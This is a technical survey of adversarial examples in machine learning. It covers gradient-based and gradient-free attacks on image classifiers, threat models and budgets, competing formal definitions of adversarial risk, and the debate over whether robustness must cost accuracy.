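# Adversarial examples: formal definitions, weak and strong attacks, and guarantees of robustness

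## What an adversarial example is and how attacks are ranked

An adversarial example is an input, usually altered from a normal one, on which a machine-learning model makes a mistake. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy an unrelated label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reviews similar results for text classifiers, which a few typos can fool, and for networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

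Adversarial examples are worth studying for security, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason. Searching for them measures a system's worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone intends to attack it. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a deliberate search is much more likely to find one.

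### Classifiers and the 2013 finding

A classifier takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. A neural network turns these numbers into one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The classifier returns the label with the highest score.

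The loss, L(x, y), measures how wrong a network's answer is. It is small when the network gives the true label y a high probability and large when it does not. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which is the direction in which a small change to them would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters the opposite way. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

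Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that very small changes to an image can change the label a network gives it. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network choose a label they had picked. With AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, they produced a set of altered photographs that the network all labelled "ostrich", at an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, but 0% under crafted changes roughly a sixteenth as large. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, so testing a model with random noise gives little information about what an attacker can do. Some of the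 altered digits also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data.

People had attacked learning systems before this. Xu and colleagues list, among others, a 2004 study of naive Bayes classifiers and a 2010 study of the spam filter SpamBayes.

### Measuring the size of a change

To speak of a "small" change one needs a distance. Take an image of three grey pixels with values (100, 150, 200), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the attacker turns it into (108, 150, 194). The changes are +8, 0 and −6. Four distances are in common use, and they give four different answers:

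| Distance | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 8 |
| ℓ2 | ordinary straight-line distance, √(8² + 0² + 6²) | 10 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 14 |
| ℓ0 | how many pixels changed at all | 2 |

The first three are p-norms, (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p goes to infinity, while ℓ0 counts the nonzero entries. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

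Once a distance is chosen, the defender can set a budget ε. The perturbation set of an image is then every altered version within distance ε of it. Most of the literature on images uses ℓ∞, and a common budget is ε = 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. A budget can also be too large to be useful. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift each value by more than half the range can turn the whole image a uniform grey, which no classifier could identify.

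The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong label, as in the ostrich example.

### Four ways to search

Given an image, its true label and a perturbation set, the attacker wants to find the point in that set where the loss is highest. Computing that point exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so practical attacks approximate it.

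The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this works so well. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. A small colour image may have 3,000 values, so 3,000 changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the total. FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier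 that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, on a 0–1 scale, the error rate rose to 99%.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, and only close to the starting point. After a full step of ε the gradient may point somewhere else entirely. Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

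The step size α is smaller than ε, and Proj returns the image to the perturbation set if a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker starts from a random point in the set and can restart from others in case one run gets stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

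The third attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that works, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the best rival label's score exceeds the score of the label the attacker wants, and is zero once the wanted label is in front. The constant c sets the trade-off, and a binary search finds the smallest c that still gives a success. Much of the attack's strength comes from the choice of f. The two authors compared seven candidates and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, and the worst was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had mostly used. Their case study was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Their result converts easily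 into the language of budgets: if the smallest change found for an image is no larger than ε, then the image falls at budget ε.

All of these attacks need gradients, whereas a gradient-free attack needs only the model's outputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses a gradient-free method called SPSA. It picks a random direction, queries the model at two points slightly ahead of and behind the current image along that direction, and estimates the slope from the difference in scores. It averages these estimates over many directions to approximate the gradient, then proceeds as in PGD. Some other gradient-free attacks use only the winning label, without scores, but they need many more queries.

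It is tempting to read the four as a ladder, and the first rung at least is firm. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single network in several ways. It classified small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and they had trained it on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training. The budget was 8/255 throughout:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
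| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |

Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy by at least ten points. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner loss give nearly the same result, and the gradient-free attack should not be ranked strongest. On a similar network, Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA left 51% accuracy where PGD left 47%, and that SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on just 0.2% of images. This is expected, because an estimated gradient is a poor substitute for the real one. The order reverses when a defence makes the real gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. On PixelDefend, which cleans up each image before classifying it, SPSA reduced accuracy to 10%, compared with 75% under the strongest attack in the original evaluation. Carlini and colleagues therefore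 recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a diagnostic, because if they beat gradient-based ones, something is probably masking the gradient. They also warn that no attack is strongest on every model.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

When a paper reports that a defence fell to a "stronger attack", this can mean three different things.

A stronger attack can mean a better search of the same perturbation set. The drop from 56.1% to 45.8% in the table came from more thorough optimisation against the same network with the same budget, so the lower figure is a better measurement of the same model. A defence is no more robust just because it takes more computing time to beat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of two equally robust defences, one of which takes an attacker ten seconds to beat and the other one second.

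A stronger attack can also mean one that is allowed a larger set of perturbations, or a set of a different shape. An attacker with ε = 16/255 has every option available at 8/255 and many more, so a model that is safe at 16/255 is also safe at 8/255, but not the other way round. Sets defined by different distances usually do not nest this way. For example, turning one pixel from black to white is a tiny change in ℓ0 but the largest possible change in ℓ∞. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. Adversarial examples outside that model may well show that the defence is of little practical use, but they do not refute its original claim.

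The last meaning is more knowledge of the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) distinguishes a static adversary, who is unaware of any defence and uses existing methods unchanged, from an adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to a few levels before classifying. A static attacker computes a change to the image without accounting for the rounding, which may then remove the change. An adaptive attacker includes the rounding in the calculation. The rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, which would stall PGD. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard workaround, which applies the real rounding when computing the model's output but ignores it when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages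 the gradient over many draws. An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defence, so one designed for an earlier defence is static when rerun unchanged on a new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that reusing attacks in this way is a common fault in published evaluations.

Knowledge of the defence is different from access to the model, though the two are easy to confuse. An attacker with white-box access has the network's full design and parameters, while one with black-box access cannot see inside the network and can usually only submit inputs and read the answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* complains that authors use these terms for slightly different threat models. Both of the adversaries that He and colleagues define have white-box access to the classifier. An attacker without it can train a substitute network, generate adversarial images against that,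 and try them on the original. These transfer attacks tend to be weaker. The network in the table above kept 64.2% accuracy when the seven-step PGD images came from an independently trained copy of it, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on unaltered images. The usual advice is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, for the same reason that cryptographers keep their keys secret and publish their algorithms.

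### Bounds from above and below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require the best possible attack on every input. When a real attack fails on an image, the set may contain no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. A measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues report 45.8%, so the true value for their network is 45.8% or lower.

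Several attacks together give a tighter bound if an image counts as robust only when all of them fail on it. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the true robust accuracy is zero, though each attack alone would suggest 50%. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), counts images this way. It runs two versions of PGD and two unrelated attacks, one of them gradient-free, all with fixed settings. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The fixed settings make scores comparable, but they also make AutoAttack a static attack in the sense above, though a broad one. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

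For some networks and some inputs, it is possible to prove that no point in the perturbation set changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and covered by such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input without a proof may still be robust. Suppose someone had proved robustness for 30% of the test images of a network that keeps 45.8% accuracy under the best known attack. The true robust accuracy would lie between 30% and 45.8%, and the remaining 15.8% would be images that nobody had either broken or certified.

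## Three formal definitions and the cases where they disagree

The previous section counted an attack as a success when the model stopped giving the original image's true label. Researchers use other criteria too, and on some models the results differ widely. Let h(x) be the label that a model gives to an input x, let c(x) be the true label, and let x′ be the attacker's altered version of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with:

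| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model's answer changes |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the model's answer differs from the original's true label |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the model is wrong about the altered input itself |

Diochnos and colleagues classify Szegedy and colleagues as using the prediction-change definition and Mądry and colleagues as using the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a mistake on x′.

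Each definition comes with two measures. The risk at budget r is the probability that a random input has an adversarial example within distance r. For error region it is

Riskᵣ(h, c) = Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

and the robustness is the average distance from a random input to its nearest adversarial example:

Rob(h, c) = E[ smallest r for which some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

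The versions for prediction change and corrupted instance differ only in the inequality at the end of each formula. When the budget is zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero. Robust accuracy, as used in the previous section, is one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

The names vary between papers. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball", because a model with zero risk must give one label to every point within distance r of x. It calls the error-region definition "exact in the ball", because a model with zero risk must give the correct label to every point in that ball.

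The prediction-change definition ignores the true label, so a model that gives every input the same label has zero risk at any perturbation budget. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) raises this objection to a related measure, which a network can satisfy by always making the same incorrect prediction.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a stricter definition. They compare the model with a reference classifier g, which in vision tasks would be a human observer. A change δ of size at most ε is adversarial only if

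h(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and h(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, x′ is an adversarial example if the model is right about x, the reference gives x and x′ the same answer, and the model is wrong about x′. If the model was already wrong about x, they treat that as an ordinary error. If the change alters the reference's answer, they see no reason to penalise the model for changing its answer too. Diochnos and colleagues call this definition a hybrid of corrupted instance and error region, because x′ has to meet the conditions of both.

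### A model that checks too many boxes

Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions on monotone conjunctions, which are functions that output 1 only if every bit on a given list is 1. As an example, each input is 100 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and distance is the number of bits flipped. The true function c requires 10 particular bits to be 1, while the model h requires those 10 and 40 others.

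The model's ordinary error rate is about 0.1%. It is wrong only when the ten bits are all 1 and at least one of the other forty is 0. The ten bits are all 1 with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the other forty almost always include a 0.

Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker must change the model's output. The model outputs 1 only when all fifty bits are 1, which happens once in 2⁵⁰ draws, so its output is 0 on practically every input. To change it to 1, the attacker must flip every 0 among the fifty bits. On average half of them are 0, so this takes 25 flips.

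The corrupted-instance definition gives almost the same average, 24.98 flips. The true label is 0 on 1,023 of every 1,024 inputs, where the attacker again has to make the model output 1. On the remaining inputs, the ten bits are already 1 and the model is nearly always wrong before the attack, so the attacker needs no flips. These inputs would each have needed about 20 flips under prediction change, so the average falls by 20/1,024.

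Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs far fewer flips. The attacker wants an x′ on which h and c disagree, which happens when all ten bits on the true list are 1 and at least one of the other forty is 0. Nearly every input already has a 0 among the forty, so the attacker only has to flip the 0s among the ten, of which there are 5 on average.

Under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, with c as the reference, almost no inputs can be attacked. The model never outputs 1 when the true label is 0, so it stays correct as long as the true label stays 0. The attacker can succeed only when all fifty bits are initially 1, by flipping one of the forty.

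| Definition | Average flips needed | Inputs that fall within 5 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 25.00 | about 2 in a billion |
| Corrupted instance | 24.98 | 0.1% |
| Error region | 5.00 | 62% |
| Suggala and colleagues | impossible for nearly all inputs | under 1 in 10¹⁵ |

After the 25 flips, all fifty bits are 1, so the model and the truth both output 1. Thus, when an attack under prediction change or corrupted instance needs any flips, the model almost always labels the altered input correctly. After the 5 flips, the truth outputs 1 but the model still outputs 0. An applicant who corrects the five missing answers and is still refused has found a real fault in the model, which counts as a weakness under attack under only one of the four definitions, error region.

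For arbitrary lists, Diochnos and colleagues prove an exact formula for prediction-change robustness, which equals half the length of the model's list plus a negligible term. They prove only bounds for the other two definitions. Corrupted-instance robustness lies between 1/4 of the length of the model's list and that length plus 1/2. Error-region robustness is infinite if h and c are identical. Otherwise, it lies between 1/16 of the length of the shorter list and that length plus 1.

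Standard learning algorithms can produce models like this one. Diochnos and colleagues gave 7,232 random examples to an algorithm called Find-S, which starts with all 100 bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in a training example with true label 1. When the true list had 20 bits or more, examples with label 1 were so rare that the training set almost never contained one, and the algorithm kept all 100 bits. Prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were then about 50 flips regardless of the true list's length, while error-region robustness was about half that length, or 10 flips for a true list of 20 bits. They also tried an algorithm that limits its list to eight bits. When the true list was longer than that, all three values were close together, because the model's list was shorter than the true one.

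### A perfect model with risk 1

Prediction change and corrupted instance make the model look safer than it is in the conjunction example, but they make it look less safe than it is with parity functions. A parity function adds up a chosen set of bits and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the chosen bits are 1, 0, 1, the output is 0, and flipping any one of them changes it to 1.

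Suppose the true labeling function c is a parity function and the model h has learned it perfectly, so that h = c. Flipping any one of the bits in the parity changes both the true label and the model's answer. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the new answer is an error because it differs from the original label. Every input has such an x′ one flip away, so the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are both 1 at any budget of one flip or more. The error-region risk is 0 at every budget because the model is correct on every input.

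Gourdeau and colleagues use this example to argue for the error-region definition, which they adopt for their own results on learnability. They add that when the input space is bounded and the budget is large enough, a model can have zero corrupted-instance risk only if it gives every input the same label.

Corrupted instance is easier to check than error region. To check whether h(x′) ≠ c(x′), an evaluator has to know the true label of x′, and an attack on a single photograph may generate thousands of altered versions that no one has looked at. Wang and colleagues choose corrupted instance partly for this reason. Gourdeau and colleagues concede that it requires only the model and the label of x, and that it also applies to data where no fixed function determines the labels. Diochnos and colleagues suggest using error region to define what people want to measure and the other definitions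 to estimate it when c(x′) is unknown. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the data.

### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which all three definitions coincide. The model must classify the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x), and the true label must be the same for every x′ within the budget, so c(x′) = c(x). If both hold, then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result.

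Each condition alone makes two of the definitions agree. Prediction change and corrupted instance agree if the model is right about x, and corrupted instance and error region agree if the truth is constant nearby. In the conjunction example, the model is right on 99.9% of inputs, so prediction change and corrupted instance agree on almost all of them. But a handful of flips can change the truth, so error region can disagree with both.

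For images, an evaluator can check the first condition against the test labels. The second is harder, and Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, made measurements that bear on it. If two images with different labels were less than 2ε apart, an attacker could turn both into the same image, which would then have no single right answer under corrupted instance. Yang and colleagues therefore searched four datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ distance on a 0–1 scale:

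| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

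Every gap is wider than 2ε, with a few exceptions. Three of the 73,257 SVHN training images had to be removed before the gap reached 0.094: two copies of one picture with different labels, and one very noisy picture. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

These measurements support the second condition but do not establish it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, and that the underlying distribution may contain closer pairs too rare to appear in a test set. They also compared only photographs in the datasets, whereas the condition covers every altered image an attacker might produce, most of which resemble nothing in any dataset. Suggala and colleagues cite a 2018 user study suggesting that a budget of 0.1 is enough to change the true label of some CIFAR-10 images. Yet CIFAR-10 would pass the separation test at that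 budget, because the closest pair in its training set is 0.212 apart. When Suggala and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled whether the condition holds at the usual, smaller budgets.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that makes no errors, even when an attacker can move each input by any distance less than r. This classifier returns the label of the class nearest to its input. An input x from class y has distance 0 to y and at least 2r to every other class. After the attack, x is still less than r from y and more than r from the rest, so its label does not change. Building this classifier would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, so the proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not how to find one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that because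 such a classifier exists, it can be learned from data.

### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

The choice of definition matters most in a dispute about the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In practice there is a trade-off. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and got 93.8% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under a ten-step PGD attack. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 83.5% and raised the second to 43.5%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for classifying photographs and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve for ℓ∞ distance, the size of the change needed falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%.

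Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of this loss may be unavoidable and prove that it is for a simple artificial distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

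Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, because the noise is more than thirty times as large as the signal. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that relies on x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which drops the averaging classifier's accuracy below 1%. The same attack hardly affects x₁, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore stays 95% accurate, but it is no more accurate without an attacker.

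The theorem covers every possible classifier. If p is the probability that x₁ is right, then a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ. Ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%.

The factor of 19 arises because x₁ points to the true label in 95% of inputs and to the other label in 5%. If an attacker shifts the weak features of an input from the 95% with label y, its x₁ still points to y but its weak features now point to −y. This makes it statistically identical to an unattacked input with label −y from the 5%. No classifier can tell the two apart, so whenever it is right about the unattacked input it is wrong about the attacked one, and inputs that the attacker can disguise this way are 19 times as common. More training data would not help, since the argument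 applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

Suggala and colleagues reply that such conflicts come from the definition. Tsipras and colleagues use corrupted instance, which requires the classifier to keep answering y after the attack. But for a typical attacked input in the example above, the weak features make −y over a million times as probable as y under the original distribution. The Bayes optimal classifier, which returns the most probable label for every input, therefore answers −y. If it is the reference, the attack has changed the reference's answer and does not count as adversarial under the stricter definition.

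Suggala and colleagues prove that, under their definition and with a Bayes optimal classifier as the reference, minimising ordinary risk plus λ times adversarial risk gives a Bayes optimal classifier for any λ ≥ 0. Robustness therefore doesn't require giving up accuracy. For plain classification error, this follows mostly from the definition, since the Bayes optimal classifier has the lowest possible ordinary risk, and its adversarial risk is zero because it is itself the reference. They also prove a version for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for classification error used in training, where the result is less obvious.

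They also show that the corrupted-instance definition causes no conflict under a margin condition, which requires the Bayes optimal answer to stay the same within distance ε of practically every input. If no Bayes optimal classifier meets this condition, a large enough λ moves the result away from the most accurate classifier. They illustrate this with 100,000 points in two squares, spaced so that the condition holds for budgets up to 1. In one square 70% of points had label +1, and in the other 70% had label −1, so the best possible error is 30%. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept that error at budgets up to 1. Beyond 1, the error could rise if λ was large.

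Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They point out that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, so people may not be an example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The models may do better because they use brittle features that people ignore. A network trained to be robust has to stop using those features and loses accuracy as a result, even if some perfect classifier exists. The theorem of Suggala and colleagues does not exclude this, because it assumes a Bayes optimal reference. They note that the trade-off returns with any other reference, since minimizing the ordinary risk favours the Bayes optimal answers and minimizing the adversarial risk favours the reference's. If human judgement is the reference and the data contain predictive patterns that people cannot see, then making a classifier robust by that standard reduces its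 accuracy under the stricter definition too.

Both theorems are correct, but whether real data resemble the artificial distribution is an empirical question. Yang and colleagues argue that real data do not. The normal distributions in the example overlap, so the classes have no gap between them, and the theorem applies only when the budget is at least 2η, which is enough to reverse every weak feature. In the image datasets that Yang and colleagues measured, the gaps between classes are several times the usual budget.

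They blame the training methods instead. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% accuracy under attack on its training images, against 43.5% on test images. A real trade-off would lower accuracy on the training images too, so the 50-point gap suggests that the problem is poor generalisation to new images. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. On SVHN, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and ordinary accuracy rose from about 92% to 94%, still below the 96.7% of ordinary training. On present evidence, the trade-off in image classifiers is at least partly a shortcoming of training, but nobody has shown that better methods would eliminate it.

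Where a conflict under corrupted instance does exist, its cost can depend on which robust classifier one picks. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives an example in one dimension. Inputs with label −1 make up 10% of the data and lie evenly between −1/4 and 1/4. Inputs with label +1 lie evenly on both sides of them, out to −1 and 1. The budget is 1/8. From these numbers one can work out the following:

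| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted-instance risk |
|---|---|---|
| −1 between −1/4 and 1/4 (the truth) | 0% | 20% |
| −1 between −1/8 and 1/8 | 5% | 10% |
| +1 everywhere | 10% | 10% |

The lowest risk any classifier can reach here is 10%. Two of the classifiers reach it, and one makes half as many ordinary errors as the other. Frank suggests that choosing carefully among equally robust classifiers could ease the trade-off.

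Adversarial training is still necessary under the stricter definition. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the best possible, but which an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs without changing the reference's answer. The classifier puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features, and small changes to those features add up as they do under FGSM. They also prove that if the data occupy only a few of the available dimensions, ordinary training by gradient descent from a random start finds, with high probability, a classifier with zero ordinary error and an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

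### Whether the risk is a well-defined number

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) examines when adversarial risk has a definite value, which this section has assumed so far. For a classifier with two labels, let A be the set of inputs it labels 1. An input with true label 0 is vulnerable if it lies within ε of some point in A. Computing the risk therefore requires the probability of the enlarged set that contains A and everything within ε of it.

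Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and enlarging a measurable set can produce one that is not measurable. The usual choice of measurable sets is the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Pydi and Jog show that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose enlargement by ε is not Borel. In ordinary d-dimensional space, this problem can be solved by using the larger collection of Lebesgue measurable sets. Enlarging one of these by ε always gives another, so the risk is well defined for every classifier whose set A is Lebesgue measurable. The problem does not affect experiments on digital images, which have only finitely many possible pixel values. Pydi and Jog accept that ignoring it may do no harm in applied work, but report that doing so has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical papers.

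Theorists have also described the attacker in several ways. The attacker may choose the worst point within ε of each input separately, which is how the enlarged set arises. Alternatively, the attacker may have to use a single measurable function that moves every input by at most ε, or may use a random rule that can send the same input to different places. The attacker may also replace the whole distribution of each class with any other that can be reached without moving any probability by more than ε. These distributions form a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

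Pydi and Jog prove that three of these formulations give the same risk for two labels and a Borel set A, once the Borel sets have been suitably extended. The three are choosing the worst point, using a single function and replacing the distributions. For general loss functions, the random rule also gives the same risk if the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it never jumps upwards as one moves away from a point. Under that condition, an attacker who randomises does no better than one who applies a fixed function.

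Some papers avoid the measurability problem by using a slightly larger set, which contains every point whose distance to A is at most ε, even if a shift of size ε cannot move the point into A. If A is the open interval (0, 1), then −ε belongs to this larger set, although moving it by ε only gets it to 0, which is outside A. In d-dimensional space, the extra points have probability zero if the data have a probability density, so the larger set gives the same risk.

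All of these formulations are versions of the corrupted-instance definition. Pydi and Jog note that even a Bayes optimal classifier can have positive risk under them, and that zero risk is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues looked for this gap in image datasets. The equivalences between the formulations do not extend to the prediction-change or error-region definitions.

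## Definitions that do not rely on a fixed distance

The definitions in the previous section differ in which labels they compare, but all of them let the attacker pick any point within a fixed distance of the original. For images, the ball of allowed points stands in for "looks the same to a person". This works well if everything inside the ball keeps its meaning and most harmless changes fall inside it, but often neither condition holds.

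Large changes to an image's pixels can leave its meaning intact. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees turns dark pixels light and light pixels dark along sharp edges, which brings the ℓ∞ distance close to its maximum. A white sticker on a black car has the same effect. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defence against small changes to all pixels does not protect against small rotations. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) altered CIFAR-10 photographs by far more than the usual ℓ2 budgets, and the majority vote of human labellers was still right on 94% of them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric masks with above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty.

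Small changes can also alter what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size was imperceptible when added to the original photograph. Any ℓ2 limit that allows this noise therefore also allows the goldfinch to be replaced with the pineapple.

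### Changing the digit inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues call the usual kind of adversarial example sensitivity-based, because the model reacts to a change that it should ignore. They study the opposite failure, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. With h for the model and c for the label people give, it is an x′ for which

h(x′) = h(x), c(x′) ≠ c(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

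The model must classify x correctly, and people must still recognise x′ as a member of some class. The model's answer on x′ is correct under the corrupted-instance definition but a mistake under the error-region definition.

To produce such images from MNIST digits, the researchers took a test image, slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, and found the one closest to it. They then moved the test image towards that digit as far as the budget allowed. For ℓ0, they grouped the changed pixels into clusters and kept only those needed to change the digit. This gave 100 images for each attack, and one researcher edited 50 more by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

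| Attack | Share of images on which people saw a different digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated (25 pixels changed in the median success) | 55% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

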